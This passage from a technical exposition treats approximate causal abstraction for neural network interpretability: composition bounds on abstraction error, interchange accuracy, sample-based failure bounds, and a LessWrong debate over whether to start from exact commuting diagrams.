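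These differences matter less when the goal is only to find an abstraction. D'Acunto and colleagues allow either a Wasserstein distance or a divergence in their general learning problem, and use Kullback–Leibler divergence for Gaussian models. They point out that every distance is zero at the true abstraction. But the errors of learned abstractions don't simply add up when the high-level model is abstracted again.

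### Rischel and Weichwald's composition theorem

Rischel and Weichwald argue that a measure of abstraction error should be compositional. If one simplifies a model M to M′ and then to M″, the errors of the two steps should bound the error of going directly from M to M″. They construct a category of finite causal models with interventions and prove that their measure has this property. Their measure is the largest value, over interventions, of the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

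Their condition, described earlier, compares Do(S)_H with τ ∘ Do(π(S))_L ∘ ε_S, where ε is the intervention kernel. Let M be the middle model, and let τ′ and ε′ connect it to the high-level model. Leaving out the sets of variables, the proof is again a detour through the middle model:

d(Do_H, τ′ ∘ τ ∘ Do_L ∘ ε ∘ ε′)
≤ d(Do_H, τ′ ∘ Do_M ∘ ε′) + d(τ′ ∘ Do_M ∘ ε′, τ′ ∘ τ ∘ Do_L ∘ ε ∘ ε′).

The first term is the error of the second simplification. The second term is at most the error of the first simplification, because τ′ and ε′ are channels and can't increase the distance.

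Whether an error is small in this sense depends on the kernel. An entry of 0.21 has zero error if ε follows the old contract, but a total variation error of 0.08 if ε follows the new one. Without a kernel, one compares the models for each supplier separately. The best entry is then 0.25 under total variation, with an error of 0.05, and about 0.248 under the Jensen–Shannon metric, with an error of 0.041 (using natural logarithms). Errors in different metrics are therefore not directly comparable.

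Lorenz and Tull require exact equality in their own definitions, and refer to Rischel and Weichwald for how errors behave under composition.

### Interchange accuracy as an average error

When a network and an algorithm are both deterministic, the total variation distance between their outputs is 0 if the outputs match and 1 if they don't. An interchange accuracy of 97% therefore means an average error of 0.03 over the sampled combinations of base and source inputs, but the worst-case error is 1 if even one combination fails.

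Accuracy can also miss errors when the network outputs probabilities. The earlier swap lowers the right answer's probability from 0.99 to 0.51 and still counts as a match, but the total variation distance between the two output distributions is at least 0.48.

Average errors also add up, but only if one averages g's error over the intermediate values that f produces, including under the interventions of interest. If g fails on 3% of the values in a test set and f produces only values from that 3%, the composite can fail every time. This matters in practice for interchange interventions, which can produce unusual states.

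### What a sample can establish

Suppose 1,000 independent swaps produce no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)^1000. This probability falls to 5% at p ≈ 0.003, so the failure rate is at most about 0.3% with 95% confidence. For n swaps without a failure, the bound is approximately 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 swaps without a failure. One failure in 1,000 swaps raises the bound to about 0.47%.

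The bound has several limitations:

- It applies only to the distribution from which the researcher sampled, such as sentences with familiar names.
- The swaps must be independent. A thousand pairs built from 40 inputs reuse the same inputs many times, so they provide less evidence than a thousand pairs of fresh inputs.
- The researcher must choose the alignment before seeing the test samples. If they instead try 20 alignments on the same 1,000 swaps and keep one without failures, a simple correction for the number of attempts raises the bound to about 0.6%.

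The sample also doesn't establish the worst case. If one in 10,000 pairs fails, 1,000 samples will contain no failures about 90% of the time. With a million possible inputs there are a trillion pairs, so a failure rate of 0.3% would mean three billion failing pairs. Ruling out failures requires a proof, an exhaustive check or a deliberate search for them.

### Which exact theorems survive

A theorem about Markov categories has an approximate version in FStoch if its proof only composes channels and replaces one side of an equation with the other. Each replacement adds the error of the equation it uses. For example, if each of the six mechanisms in the petition model had an error of at most 0.01, each of the 64 Do-queries would have an error of at most 0.06. Error does not accumulate in the other direction, from queries to mechanisms, when the alignment meets the conditions for a mechanism-level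 abstraction. Each mechanism's equation is then the equation for one particular Do-query, so an error of at most 0.01 on all queries means an error of at most 0.01 on each mechanism.

Only a deterministic map slides past a copy exactly, but a little noise introduces only a small error. Suppose a channel flips a bit with probability 0.01. Copying the bit and sending each copy through the channel independently gives a distribution at distance 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.02 from the one obtained by sending the bit through once and copying the output.

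Unconditional independence is also stable. If the joint distribution of X and Y is within 0.01 of a distribution that makes them independent, it is within 0.03 of the product of its own marginals.

Results that rely on conditionals are much more fragile, because computing a conditional involves division. Suppose A is 1 with probability 0.01, and two joint distributions differ only in whether B is always 0 or always 1 when A = 1. These joint distributions are at distance 0.01, but their conditionals given A = 1 are at distance 1.

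The same problem affects the estimate of the effect of smoking. Only 3% of people in that example were non-smokers with tar, and a third of them had no cancer. Moving this one percentage point from "no cancer" to "cancer" raises the calculated cancer rate from 76% to 97% if tar is forced to be present, and from 54% to 67% if everyone is made to smoke. The identification formula is still correct for each exact distribution, but similar observed distributions don't guarantee similar effects.

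When an abstraction holds only approximately, the high-level answer is also no longer unique. With a tolerance of 0.06, any failure rate from 0.24 to 0.26 is acceptable for the merged suppliers, whereas an exact abstraction allows only one.

Finally, "within 0.05" can't replace the equals sign in a chain of equations, because errors can add up. A rate of 0.25 is within 0.05 of both 0.2 and 0.3, but 0.2 and 0.3 are 0.1 apart. Di Giorgio and colleagues avoid this problem in cryptography by considering processes that depend on a security parameter, such as the length of a key. They treat two processes as equivalent if the distance between them approaches zero as the parameter grows. A fixed guess matches a random n-bit key with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so guessing is equivalent to always failing. Replacing any part of a diagram with an equivalent part then gives an equivalent diagram, so ordinary diagrammatic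 reasoning works. A single trained network has no such parameter, so one has to track the actual errors.

### Whether to start from exact diagrams

Most useful abstractions leak, meaning that omitted details sometimes affect the result, and researchers disagree about whether an exact equation is the right starting point. One discussion on the forum LessWrong concerns *Research agenda*, which proposes a way to formalise abstractions of computations such as neural networks. The proposal describes a computation by its memory states and a function f that performs one step. An abstraction consists of a function A from memory states to simpler states and a simplified step f′ such that A ∘ f = f′ ∘ A.

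According to the proposal, most abstractions in practice will satisfy this equation only approximately. The proposal suggests adding a probability distribution over inputs or memory states and making the simplified step random. It also notes that exactness is not enough, since the equation holds perfectly for two useless abstractions, one that keeps the whole computation and one that maps every state to the same value. A good abstraction should also be small and help predict the aspects of the output that matter.

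One commenter objected to calling the exact case "abstraction" and everything else "approximate abstraction", and argued that leaks and the problems they cause should be central to the theory. The commenter saw only a 20% chance that an AI safety result would be useful if it required diagrams to commute exactly, and thought such a result would probably leave out 90% of the necessary work.

The proposal's author agreed that almost all abstractions hold only approximately, but was unsure how much difficulty this adds, since errors might accumulate and become hard to control. Other problems, such as finding consistent abstractions efficiently, already arise in the exact case. The author therefore considered it reasonable to start there as long as the insights carry over to the approximate case, and was tentatively optimistic that most would.

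The composition bound partly supports the author, because errors in a diagram of fixed size grow at most additively. But the commenter's concern is justified for long computations. If each step has an error of 0.01, the bound after 100 steps is 1, which guarantees nothing. The real error can also be large, since if each step independently goes wrong with probability 0.01 and later steps never correct the mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 steps is 63%. If each simplified step instead multiplies earlier errors by at most 0.9, the total never exceeds 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1. Whether the exact theory carries over therefore depends on the computation as well as the error at each step.

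The two sides agreed that what makes an abstraction good depends largely on its intended use. An approximate equation usually requires a distribution over inputs and a measure of how serious different mistakes are, while the exact equation depends on neither.

In *ejenner's shortform*, the author later listed purely theoretical work without collaborators or good mentorship among several research mistakes, and no longer considered it "time well spent in expectation". This judgement concerns the conditions for such research and leaves open whether exact diagrams are a good place to start.
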